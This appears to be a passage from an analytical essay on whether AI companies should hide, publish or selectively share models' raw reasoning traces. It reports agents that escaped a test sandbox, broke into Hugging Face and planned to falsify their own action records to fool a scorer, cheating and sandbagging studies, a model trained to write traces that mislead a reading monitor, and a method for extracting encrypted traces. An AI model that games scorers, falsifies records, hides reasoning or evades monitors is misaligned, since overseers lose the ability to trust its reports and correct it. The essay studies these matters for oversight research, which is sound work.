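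In the later campaigns, the operators tried to extract the traces themselves. They sent an encrypted trace from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out its contents. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the server decrypts the trace for the model. Independent researchers had shown in July that this method worked against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. After the companies responded to their report, the researchers could no longer extract traces this way. This is the background to the limits on reusing encrypted traces that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026.

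OpenAI has since tested its newer protections against automated attacks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54% for GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are OpenAI's own tests, but the higher figures are an awkward admission about its flagship model.

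### How much protection hiding gives

Developers present copying as both a safety problem and a commercial one. A student model can learn the teacher's abilities without its refusals, so a rival's copy might help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse to assist. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, includes a section on why exact traces need protection for cyber safety.

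The evidence comes from an internal OpenAI study described in OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of one student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy got the exact traces, and the other got what an ordinary user sees, including the summaries. The student with the exact traces usually did better after this fine-tuning. After OpenAI trained both students further, that student did better only at the largest amount of computing tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less computing. OpenAI concluded that protecting traces may limit the transfer of offensive cyber abilities, and the result supports little more than that.

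Outside researchers have tested the same defence by attacking it. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained an "inversion model" to generate a full reasoning trace from a question, an answer and a summary of the trace. The training data came from an open-weight reasoning model, whose traces another model had summarized. The trained inversion model could then generate full traces from the output of a closed model whose raw traces no outsider had seen.

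Researchers used an inversion model to invent reasoning traces for GPT-5 mini, then trained a small student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them. The student scored 77.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, against 56.8% for a student trained only on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. On JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, the scores were 42.3% and 11.7%. Invented traces can be useful without matching the real ones. In a test with R1, where the researchers could compare the two, students improved even though the overlap in wording was only moderate (an F1 score of about 53 out of 100 when the inversion model had learned from a weaker model).

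The experiment used a small student model on school and competition problems, and exact traces may matter more for copying a frontier model that can find security holes. But together with OpenAI's own mixed result, the experiment suggests that hiding traces makes copying more laborious without preventing it, because a rival can still learn a good deal from millions of answers.

### Whether commerce alone explains the choice

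OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding its traces and never said how much that reason mattered. A sceptic might say that OpenAI would have hidden them anyway and that the monitoring argument is a pretext.

Protecting monitoring and preventing copying would lead to different rules. To protect monitoring, a company would only have to keep people's reactions to traces out of training, so it could sell raw traces to a programmer who doesn't rate them or show them to anyone. A company worried about copying can't make that exception so easily, because the programmer may be working for a rival. OpenAI makes no such exception, and it also limits the reuse of encrypted copies, which isn't necessary for monitoring.

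OpenAI advises keeping the gpt-oss models' traces from end users, even though any rival can already read them. A commercial motive doesn't obviously explain that advice, but a concern about unvetted text does. Both motives are probably real, with the fear of copying behind most of the strictness towards programmers and the concern about content behind more of the caution towards the public. A commercial motive would not make the monitoring argument wrong, because OpenAI's experiment on penalties would have had the same result whatever the company stood to gain.

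### Whether outsiders can check that a trace is untrained

The hardest objection to answer is that the case for hiding raw traces depends on trusting the company. OpenAI hides the trace so that it can avoid training it to look acceptable, but hiding it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has avoided this. The known lapses became public because the companies disclosed them. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence, the most important missing fact was how much reinforcement learning the models had undergone, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer found the account reasonable for a reader who trusts the company and "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes it reports selectively.

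Public display would only partly solve this. The penalized agent's trace in OpenAI's experiment read like ordinary debugging, and a reader without the baseline agent's trace to compare would have had no reason to suspect it. Readers could not have learned from R1's traces alone that DeepSeek shaped the model's use of "I". They know because DeepSeek described its training. Raw text would still let outsiders notice changes, such as a new model that stops mentioning tests or graders.

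They can't do that with closed models, even when the question is pressing. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) covered a dispute in which AI safety researchers argued in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in readable text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report exactly this. Under the European Union's code of practice, the report goes to the AI Office, which oversees such models.

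Checking how a model was trained would require access to the training records. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who can see model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. It will publish its findings, though OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same access as an employee and that these terms give them less.

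## The case for showing raw traces

### Anthropic's reasons and reservations

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its raw traces visible, it gave three reasons for showing them. The first was trust, since users who can watch the model work can check its answers more easily and may get better ones. The second was alignment research, which studies whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its output to look for deception. The third was that the traces were interesting. Some staff with backgrounds in mathematics and physics found Claude's reasoning eerily similar to their own in the way it explored many angles and checked answers two or three times.

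The alignment reason doesn't obviously require public display, because Anthropic can compare traces with answers on its own servers. It supports public display only if people outside the company also do this research.

Anthropic listed drawbacks in the same post. Users might find the thinking impersonal, and its wrong turns and half-baked ideas would frustrate some of them. The trace might not be faithful, so monitoring it couldn't support strong arguments about a model's safety. Attackers might study the trace to plan better jailbreaks. Anthropic added, "much more speculatively", that a model might think in less predictable ways, or hide some thoughts, if it learned during training that its thoughts would be on display.

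Anthropic expected "these latter concerns" to become particularly acute with more capable models, which would pose more of a risk if misaligned. The phrase most naturally refers to the jailbreaks and the hidden thoughts. Anthropic did not predict the same for faithfulness or the impersonal tone, and it did not mention copying by rivals, which became prominent in the later case for hiding traces.

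An essay from the same week, *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025), made the trust argument more simply, saying that users enjoy seeing traces and that seeing them builds trust. That is probably true, but trust that comes from enjoying a text may be misplaced, as DeepSeek acknowledged about R1's use of "I". The essay also claimed that traces are how the public learns about the "internal representations" of language models. This goes too far, since those representations are numbers inside the model and the public was reading its output, which taught them how these models write.

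### What developers did with Gemini's raw thoughts

Better evidence for the trust argument comes from people who lost access to Gemini's raw thoughts in AI Studio in May 2025. Ji_LingXuan's complaint on Google's developer forum drew 107 likes and a long series of replies, many of which explain in some detail how the writers had used the raw thoughts.

Developers mostly used the traces to find out where a prompt had gone wrong. Gemini's thinking broke the request down into goals, so a developer could see a misreading there and correct the prompt. One participant in Ji_LingXuan's thread had often caught a model subtly misunderstanding a requirement, or failing to process a document and then responding as if it had found it. Another kept finding that they had left out crucial context and the model had filled the gap with a wrong assumption, which the answer often didn't mention.

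Suppose a developer writes a long prompt requesting a table of last year's sales "net of returns", and the model interprets this as a request for a separate returns column. The answer would be a neat table with the wrong totals. The raw trace might contain the sentence "the user wants returns listed separately", from which the developer could see which three words to change. A summary such as "I'm now building the sales table" would omit the misreading.

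Some developers also used the traces to check that the model was following their standing instructions. One looked through the reasoning in long conversations to decide which parts still helped and which were abandoned attempts that only took up the model's attention. Others learned from the model's method or found its brainstorming more useful than the answer.

A few users valued the raw thoughts because they were blunter than the answers. One participant in Ji_LingXuan's thread, whose post got 24 likes, wrote that the thinking described flaws in their work, while the answer avoided the problem and praised them. Another remembered thoughts saying that the user was clearly wrong but that it was better to stay polite. These accounts are recollections rather than saved traces, but they describe ordinary users coming across the kind of contradiction that Anthropic's researchers had been looking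 for.

Almost everyone who wrote thought the summaries were a poor substitute for raw traces. One developer in Ji_LingXuan's thread complained that the same paragraph often appeared two or three times in a row. Another thought the summaries were often "just plain wrong" because a smaller model had misread the main model's reasoning. That may be so, but the writer could no longer see the reasoning, and a bad summary of a sensible trace would have looked much like a good summary of a confused one.

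A thread like this attracts angry users, and nobody in it measured anything. Many of them also disliked the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had released earlier that month, and some blamed the summaries for worse answers. Google replied that the model still reasoned in full and that the summary came afterwards, so the new version is a likelier cause. The complaints about debugging are more credible because they are specific and Google accepted them.

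### What Google answered and what followed

In reply to Ji_LingXuan and the others, a Google employee acknowledged that the summaries lacked the "depth and nuance" developers needed, especially for debugging prompts and checking the model's assumptions. A product manager for the Gemini API then promised developers in Ji_LingXuan's thread early notice of changes and asked them to help Google get the summaries to the right level of detail, but promised nothing about raw text.

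Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave a fuller answer on or after 31 May, judging by the date of an earlier post in Ji_LingXuan's thread. He told Ji_LingXuan and the other developers that the value of raw thoughts was clear, that wanting them in the API as well seemed reasonable, and that restoring them to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He defended summaries in the Gemini app, where very few people read the thinking.

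Kilpatrick also said that Google had removed raw thoughts from the API some months earlier, but had kept them in AI Studio at the time because developers needed them there. He didn't explain why this reason no longer applied, and a developer asked him about it. Kilpatrick could imagine raw thoughts eventually becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more inside their reasoning steps, such as using tools.

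Google therefore promised early notice and better summaries, and offered to consider the rest. More than a year later, its API still provided summaries of the "raw thoughts" but had no field for the thoughts themselves.

### Why researchers need the text

Without the raw trace, a developer can still tell whether a corrected prompt works, but researchers who study traces have no such shortcut. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay on disclosure, points out that outsiders have few tools to assess how well a summary reflects the full trace, and fewer still to assess how well the trace reflects the model's reasoning. If a company withholds the text, they can't assess either. They also can't repeat the company's own findings. For example, others can try OpenAI's experiment with penalized thoughts on an open-weight model, but not on the model OpenAI used.

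Even OpenAI couldn't get full traces from some competitors' models. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) compared OpenAI's models with three from other companies that gave access to full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was then ten months old. Anthropic had since released several other models, but OpenAI couldn't test them in the same way.

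OpenAI published part of its test suite, and others have since used it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied it to an experimental relative of Google's open-weight Gemma. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, even though its traces were shorter, and shorter traces usually give a monitor less information. One of the three kinds of test produced no result because DiffusionGemma did not misbehave on the only open dataset of that kind.

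*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of the evaluations on 12 models to study how monitorability relates to controllability. Controllability is how well a model follows instructions about what to write in its trace, such as to add something, adopt a style or leave something out. OpenAI had used it as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. The newer paper found that the relationship depends on the instruction and the evaluation, so a single controllability score could mislead.

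*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, raises open questions about which kinds of training pressure damage monitorability and how much of each is tolerable, whether models write differently if they know that someone reads their traces, and which architectures hide more of the reasoning. A developer can study these questions on its own closed models, but if only the developer can see the raw traces, everyone else has just one account of each model, from the company that sells it.

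### Whether the trace reports what produced the answer

In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, disputes that a raw trace describes how the model reached its answer. The arguments above may seem to depend on that assumption. In several experiments, models trained on false traces with correct results learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen traces. Kambhampati adds that most users can't make sense of the raw text, and that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem.

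If he is right, showing traces could do harm, because readers would mistake them for explanations. Later research gives him some support, but it doesn't show that traces are uninformative.

#### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them. In each, a monitor tries to predict something about a model's behaviour from what the model wrote. There are three designs:

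- In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint. If the behaviour changes, the monitor has to find signs of the hint's influence in the trace.
- A process evaluation uses a problem with only a few valid routes to a solution, which experts have listed. The monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property evaluation, the researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

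A monitor could catch every cheat by accusing everyone, so the score for the last design combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of honest runs that it clears. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports their geometric mean:

g = √(sensitivity × specificity)

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. One that flags every run scores zero because it clears none of the honest ones.

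OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed about level. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

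The researchers also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude. They found that a smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computation and loses a little ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

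The most useful evidence for showing raw traces came from follow-up questions. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitorability improved more when the monitor saw both the new trace and the new answer than when it saw only the new answer. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but reveal more in their traces. Someone who sees only answers therefore can't learn as much from follow-up questions as someone who also sees the traces.

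OpenAI warns that its tests may lack realism and that its evidence comes from only two training runs. The results are also from 2025 and may not hold for later models, given the dispute about GPT-6 Astra's readable reasoning.

Even a high score wouldn't establish faithfulness. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility, which is whether a person can follow the trace, from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They found that both were high in several frontier models. But a trace that shows the three divisions used to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 has full coverage even if the model had the answer, 21, before it wrote the trace.

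#### Answers that come before the end of the trace

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested how often something like this happens. They cut a trace after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends the thinking, and made the model answer at once. The resulting sequence of answers, from A₀ (no reasoning) to Aₙ (the full trace), showed when the answer last changed.

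For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the shares of examples in which the answer never changed, after the researchers had filtered out brief flips:

| Task | Examples | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
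| Choosing a tool | 1,000 | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1,000 | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 1,000 | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Problems with numeric answers | 500 | 23.5% | 14.6% |

The trace rarely mattered for picking a tool from a short list, as expected for a task that hardly requires one. The answer usually changed on numeric problems, where intermediate results are most useful. Some of the multiple-choice matches must also be luck, since a model guessing at random among four options would match its eventual answer a quarter of the time. Even on much harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the answer last changed.

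Text written after the answer has settled may still be useful as a check that happened to confirm the result. When Datta and colleagues used a small program that read Qwen3-4B's internal state to stop it early, they saved about 500 tokens per query and lost less than 2% in accuracy, so the checking helped slightly. Still, their finding means that readers can't assume the last argument in a trace decided the answer. They did not test substantially larger models.

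#### Computation that leaves no text

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, looked for reasoning that models don't write out. They told 13 frontier models to answer immediately, without a trace, and placed filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every problem, so it could not contain information about any of them. The synthetic tasks were four-digit multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in short programs.

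Some models did better with the filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic. Others gained nothing, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on multiplication. The paper reports improvements of up to 13 percentage points. Its table also shows a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves for that model and caution that selection effects may have influenced the result.

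They then gave Opus 4.5 a second task to do without writing out its reasoning. It had to multiply two numbers, but write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. To comply, the model had to determine whether the product was odd without writing it down. Filler raised its success rate in the relevant cases from 33.5% to 44.5% and didn't make its multiplication worse. Filler made no significant difference on two harder rules.

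This limits what any trace can reveal, but so far the limit is narrow. Baherwani and colleagues say that the gains are small compared with those from an ordinary written trace, and that they have not shown a model evading a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour. Opus 4.5 was also following an instruction, not pursuing a hidden goal of its own. When a problem is too long for the model to solve internally, it still has to write out its reasoning.

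### What follows for the argument

These results rule out treating a trace as a transcript of the model's reasoning, but developers can still use traces to debug a prompt. If a trace suggests that the model misread an instruction, the developer can rewrite the instruction and check the next answer. If the trace was misleading, the fix fails and the developer has made one extra request. Kambhampati's objection applies more strongly to people who can't run such a test, such as someone reading a trace to decide whether to believe a medical answer.

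The objection is also a poor argument for secrecy, because the public would have less reason to distrust traces if every developer had hidden them. The best evidence for the objection comes from people who had the raw traces. Datta and colleagues had to cut traces sentence by sentence and restart the model from each cut, which isn't possible with the summaries and encrypted copies that closed services provide.

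### Evidence of cause and evidence of voice

Explaining why a model gave an answer requires a faithful trace, or an experiment that makes up for an unfaithful one. But the raw text is enough to study how a trace is written, even if the trace is unfaithful. Similarly, a politician's memoir may be excellent evidence of how the politician writes even if it gives a false reason for a resignation.

One of Baherwani and colleagues' side experiments shows how far the two can come apart. They trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to solve problems while misleading any other model that read its trace. Its reward was

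R = 1[right answer] − Pr(a base model answers correctly after reading the trace)

The first term is 1 if the model's own answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The second increases with how much the trace helps the reader. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong conclusion. It ignored that argument and gave its original answer. A reader could correctly report that the trace contains "wait" followed by a reversal, but would be wrong to infer that the model had changed its mind.

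Different claims therefore need different evidence, even when they are about the same few lines.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The trace has "I" in most of its sentences | The raw text |
| The trace says "the user" where the answer says "you" | The raw text and the answer |
| The model changed its answer at the word "wait" | An experiment, such as forcing an answer just before and just after it |
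| The model praised the work because it wanted to please | Evidence that the trace is faithful on this point |
| The assistant persona did the reasoning | Evidence about the model's internals or training, as well as the voice |

The last row is where the distinction stops helping, since a developer can train a mannerism such as R1's "I" into a trace.

Doubts about faithfulness are therefore no reason to withhold traces when the claims are about voice, although the risks of copying and harmful content might be. Those risks depend partly on how much text a company releases, and some uses require less than others. A developer fixing a broken prompt needs the trace of that particular request. A study of voice could work with a few hundred traces on everyday subjects, together with their answers, far fewer than the thousands of requests in a copying campaign. But someone other than the company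 would have to choose the questions, whereas OpenAI chose them for the o1-preview traces it published in 2024.

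## The case for giving raw traces to selected readers only

Some uses of raw traces need only a few of them, so a company could give the public a summary and share the original text with a smaller group of people who have a use for it and some duty to handle it carefully. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* calls this kind of arrangement "graduated transparency". Under its version, businesses that use a model in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to validate their methods, and regulators of high-risk systems would get auditable decision processes.

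Most of the feared harm from releasing raw traces comes from strangers and from scale, and limiting access to selected readers reduces both. An evaluator who reads a thousand traces in OpenAI's offices, under contract, is unlikely to train a rival model on them and doesn't give ratings that could feed back into the model's training. A researcher can still find a deceptive plan in a trace that the public can't read. But this approach leaves out people like the programmers who complained to Google about Gemini, who had a good use for the traces of their own requests but are far too numerous to vet.

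### Readers selected by role

OpenAI says that implementers, who run gpt-oss and build products on it, may read the raw trace for analysis and safety research but should not show it to their end users. OpenAI's reasons are that the trace might contain harmful content or reveal information the implementer wants to keep private, such as the model's instructions.

Suppose a phone company tells its assistant to offer departing customers 10% off, and to go up to 25% only if they insist. The answer would mention 10%, but the trace might well mention both figures while the model decides which to offer, and a customer who read it would know to insist. Here the second reason protects the company at the customer's expense, which makes it a weaker justification than the first.

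Implementers of gpt-oss can hardly avoid handling its raw traces. The model can call tools, such as a search engine, in the middle of its reasoning, and the implementer's program must keep sending the earlier reasoning back until the model gives a final answer. OpenAI's data format has separate fields for the raw trace and a summary. OpenAI recommends that products show the summary, written by a model that also blocks harmful content.

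Nobody can enforce the rule, which restricts what products display but leaves access to the traces open. Anyone who downloads the model becomes an implementer without applying or signing anything, and a hobbyist who runs it at home is both implementer and end user. People who want to study the traces can therefore select themselves.

### Readers selected by vetting

With closed models, the developer has to choose the readers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that several organizations read GPT-5's raw traces while testing the model. Some misconduct, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), might be visible only in those traces. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit what they write to the company for approval. It offers to pay all of them, regardless of the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI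 systems can do on their own, accepts no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, a model's outputs count as confidential if the public can't yet use the model. Its raw traces may stay confidential even after the model is released. METR has said it can freely publish findings that depended only on access that is now public, and the public has never had access to the raw traces of OpenAI's closed models.

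OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report of 7 August 2025 before publication. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the public version left out, including some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, and said that none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions. But the omitted extracts would have helped readers who want to know how GPT-5 writes, because a long extract shows much more of its style than a line or two.

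For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that November, METR gave an exact account of its reading. It analyzed 81 transcripts with visible reasoning:

- 30 from scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die
- 20 from tests of strategies for subversion
- 31 from research programming tasks

METR first got access to visible traces nine days before it sent OpenAI a draft. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The public got two short excerpts from the traces.

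Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published joint work with OpenAI in September 2025 that included excerpts from raw traces. OpenAI was both a partner and the owner of the text, so the arrangement included its agreement to publication. By May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) was arguing that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internals, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its trace.

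The terms of access have varied since. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR raw traces from their most capable internal models. None of them had the right to approve the report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves, or withdraw silently before approving any of that information for release. METR may be the only outside group to have read raw traces from all four companies in one exercise. It acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

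In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with raw traces through the API, and OpenAI again had its approval right. METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It found this partly reassuring, since a company that notices and reports overt misconduct would probably notice something worse, and it gave some of the credit to OpenAI's policy of not training against the trace. But a future model with a cleaner record might worry METR more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. METR says that testing a model before release can't determine whether this has happened without deep access to the company's internal systems.

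All of this depends on developers inviting outside readers. METR lists 15 reports on particular models up to September 2026, and 12 of them involved the developer. The other three are about open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose traces METR could read without asking for access.

### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest account of such a reading is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which followed an attack in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were working on a test of hacking skills, supposedly in isolation, when they found a way to exchange messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises analyzing about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces. Many of the transcripts ran to millions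 of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

From the traces and the agents' messages, the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, although the break-in looked like an attempt to steal answer keys. Many agents also planned to falsify the records of their own actions. Wherever the investigators saw an agent's reasons for planning this, it was trying to fool the scorer, not people. These motives would have been much less clear from the actions alone, which is a strong argument for letting somebody read the raw text.

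OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. It also gave other feedback, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim snippets from the traces. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They put paraphrases in curly brackets and added angle brackets where they weren't sure what the model had meant. A paraphrase can preserve an agent's motive, but it loses the original wording. Even the verbatim snippets contain ellipses, and the investigators added bold type for emphasis, so the snippets are poor evidence about formatting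 or how a longer passage flows.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

By then, METR was already inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes 11 weeks of access to internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff, but doesn't list raw traces. METR's statement on the terms, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

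For example, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR said that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

In November, OpenAI acted on its own pledge by signing the agreements with four assessors. These agreements also allow redactions. Outsiders now have more access to these companies than they did in 2025, but the public still mostly receives the outsiders' conclusions.

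### What 20 excerpts leave open

Evaluators look for misconduct, so they tend to quote traces that contain it. The Hugging Face snippets were selected in several steps. OpenAI searched the transcripts for keywords, such as the name of the agents' message board. AI agents then picked out interesting passages, the investigators chose among them, and OpenAI's limit narrowed the selection further. These steps made sense for investigating an attack but were unlikely to produce passages typical of an ordinary chat. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended for its products, so users had never talked to it.

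Suppose that an evaluator has 100,000 traces, 1,000 of which involve misconduct, and publishes excerpts from 20 of those 1,000. The model calls itself "I" in 4 of the 20. Assume, generously, that these 20 represent the misconduct traces perfectly, so that 20% of them use "I". If q is the share among the other 99,000 traces, the overall share is

p = 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × q

The excerpts don't show how often ordinary traces use "I" (q), so the overall share (p) could be anywhere from 0.2%, if they never do, to 99.2%, if they always do. Another 180 excerpts chosen in the same way wouldn't narrow this range. But if the evaluator drew 20 traces at random from the whole collection and 16 used "I", the overall share would probably be between 58% and 92%. With 400 random traces and the same proportion, the margin would shrink to about four points either way.

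Selected excerpts can still prove that something happens. One genuine passage without a single grammatical subject shows that a model sometimes writes like that. But it isn't safe to assume that a model writes all its traces in the same manner, which would make the selection harmless. An agent millions of tokens into a hacking task may write quite differently from a model helping someone apologize to a sister.

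### Publishing counts instead of text

Supporters of selected access can reasonably reply that evaluators could correct for this without publishing any text. They could draw traces at random, count features such as "I", "the user" and hedges, and publish a table comparing the rates in the traces with those in the answers. The table would be of little use for training a rival's model and wouldn't reveal anyone's instructions. If the evaluators also published their counting program, other people could run it on open-weight models and compare the results.

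They already publish such figures about misconduct. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls (actions such as running a command) in at least 96 transcripts, and found that at least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with transcripts. For another question they used a random sample of 30. METR's comments on style are vaguer. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR mentions limited evidence that the traces had less "non-standard language" than GPT-5's, but elsewhere it describes the two models' traces as similar in character overall. Readers could have judged the size of the difference if METR had given a rate per thousand words for each model.

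Counts depend on definitions. Earlier estimates of tampering were closer to 50% than 20% because they used looser criteria that also covered some other forms of cheating. The word "I" is much easier to count, but evaluators would have to decide what qualifies as a hedge. Developers may also want to keep some numbers secret. OpenAI removed some quantitative detail about the Hugging Face data to protect its intellectual property, although rates per thousand words would at least not reveal the traces' length.

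Getting the right traces would be harder. A random sample of hacking transcripts would represent only hacking, so the evaluator would need to ask the model everyday questions and read what it wrote. METR's API access to GPT-5.6 Sol seems sufficient for this. The kind of access the Hugging Face investigators had would not be enough, because they couldn't ask the internal model new questions.

METR is unlikely to prioritize studying how a model drafts a birthday speech, even though a few hundred everyday questions would be a small job compared with 1,300 enormous transcripts. Its mission is to assess catastrophic risks, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

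The public would also have to trust the counts, and couldn't use them to look for a mannerism that nobody had thought to count. Publishing a few complete traces, drawn at random from harmless everyday requests such as writing a birthday speech, would help with both problems. This seems a small request, since OpenAI has already let outsiders publish up to thirty snippets about an attack by its own agents.

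## Whether a summary can reveal the voice of the trace behind it

Few outsiders can read a closed model's raw traces, but any customer of its API can collect thousands of summaries and count how often they use "I", "the user" or "maybe". Those counts would describe the traces only if the summarizer kept their wording, and developers have published very little about whether it does.

### What developers say about their summarizers

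Claude's summarizer is a separate model, and the reasoning model never receives its output. According to Anthropic, the summarizer preserves the "key ideas" of the thinking and adds so little delay that the summary can be streamed. Willison's *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* quotes an early warning from the company that the text might arrive in a "chunky" pattern, with pauses between the pieces. Both details suggest that the summarizer works through a trace in portions and starts before the reasoning model has finished, so it would summarize the beginning of a trace without access to the end.

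Google calls its summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". According to Google's API guide, a customer who streams the response gets rolling summaries while the model is still thinking, and a customer who waits for the whole response gets a single final one. The same trace could therefore have two differently worded summaries, depending only on how the customer requested the response. *Gemini の思考*, Google's Japanese guide to the same feature, warns that images and certain other kinds of thinking may come without a text summary.

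OpenAI, which lets customers choose between concise and detailed summarizers on some models, has disclosed a little more in its safety reports. According to the *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI used one summarizer to write the summaries ChatGPT users saw for its first reasoning models, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini. It trained the summarizer not to produce disallowed content. Developers rarely name their summarizer model, but OpenAI's *deep research system card* says that a "custom-prompted" o3-mini wrote the summaries for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports.

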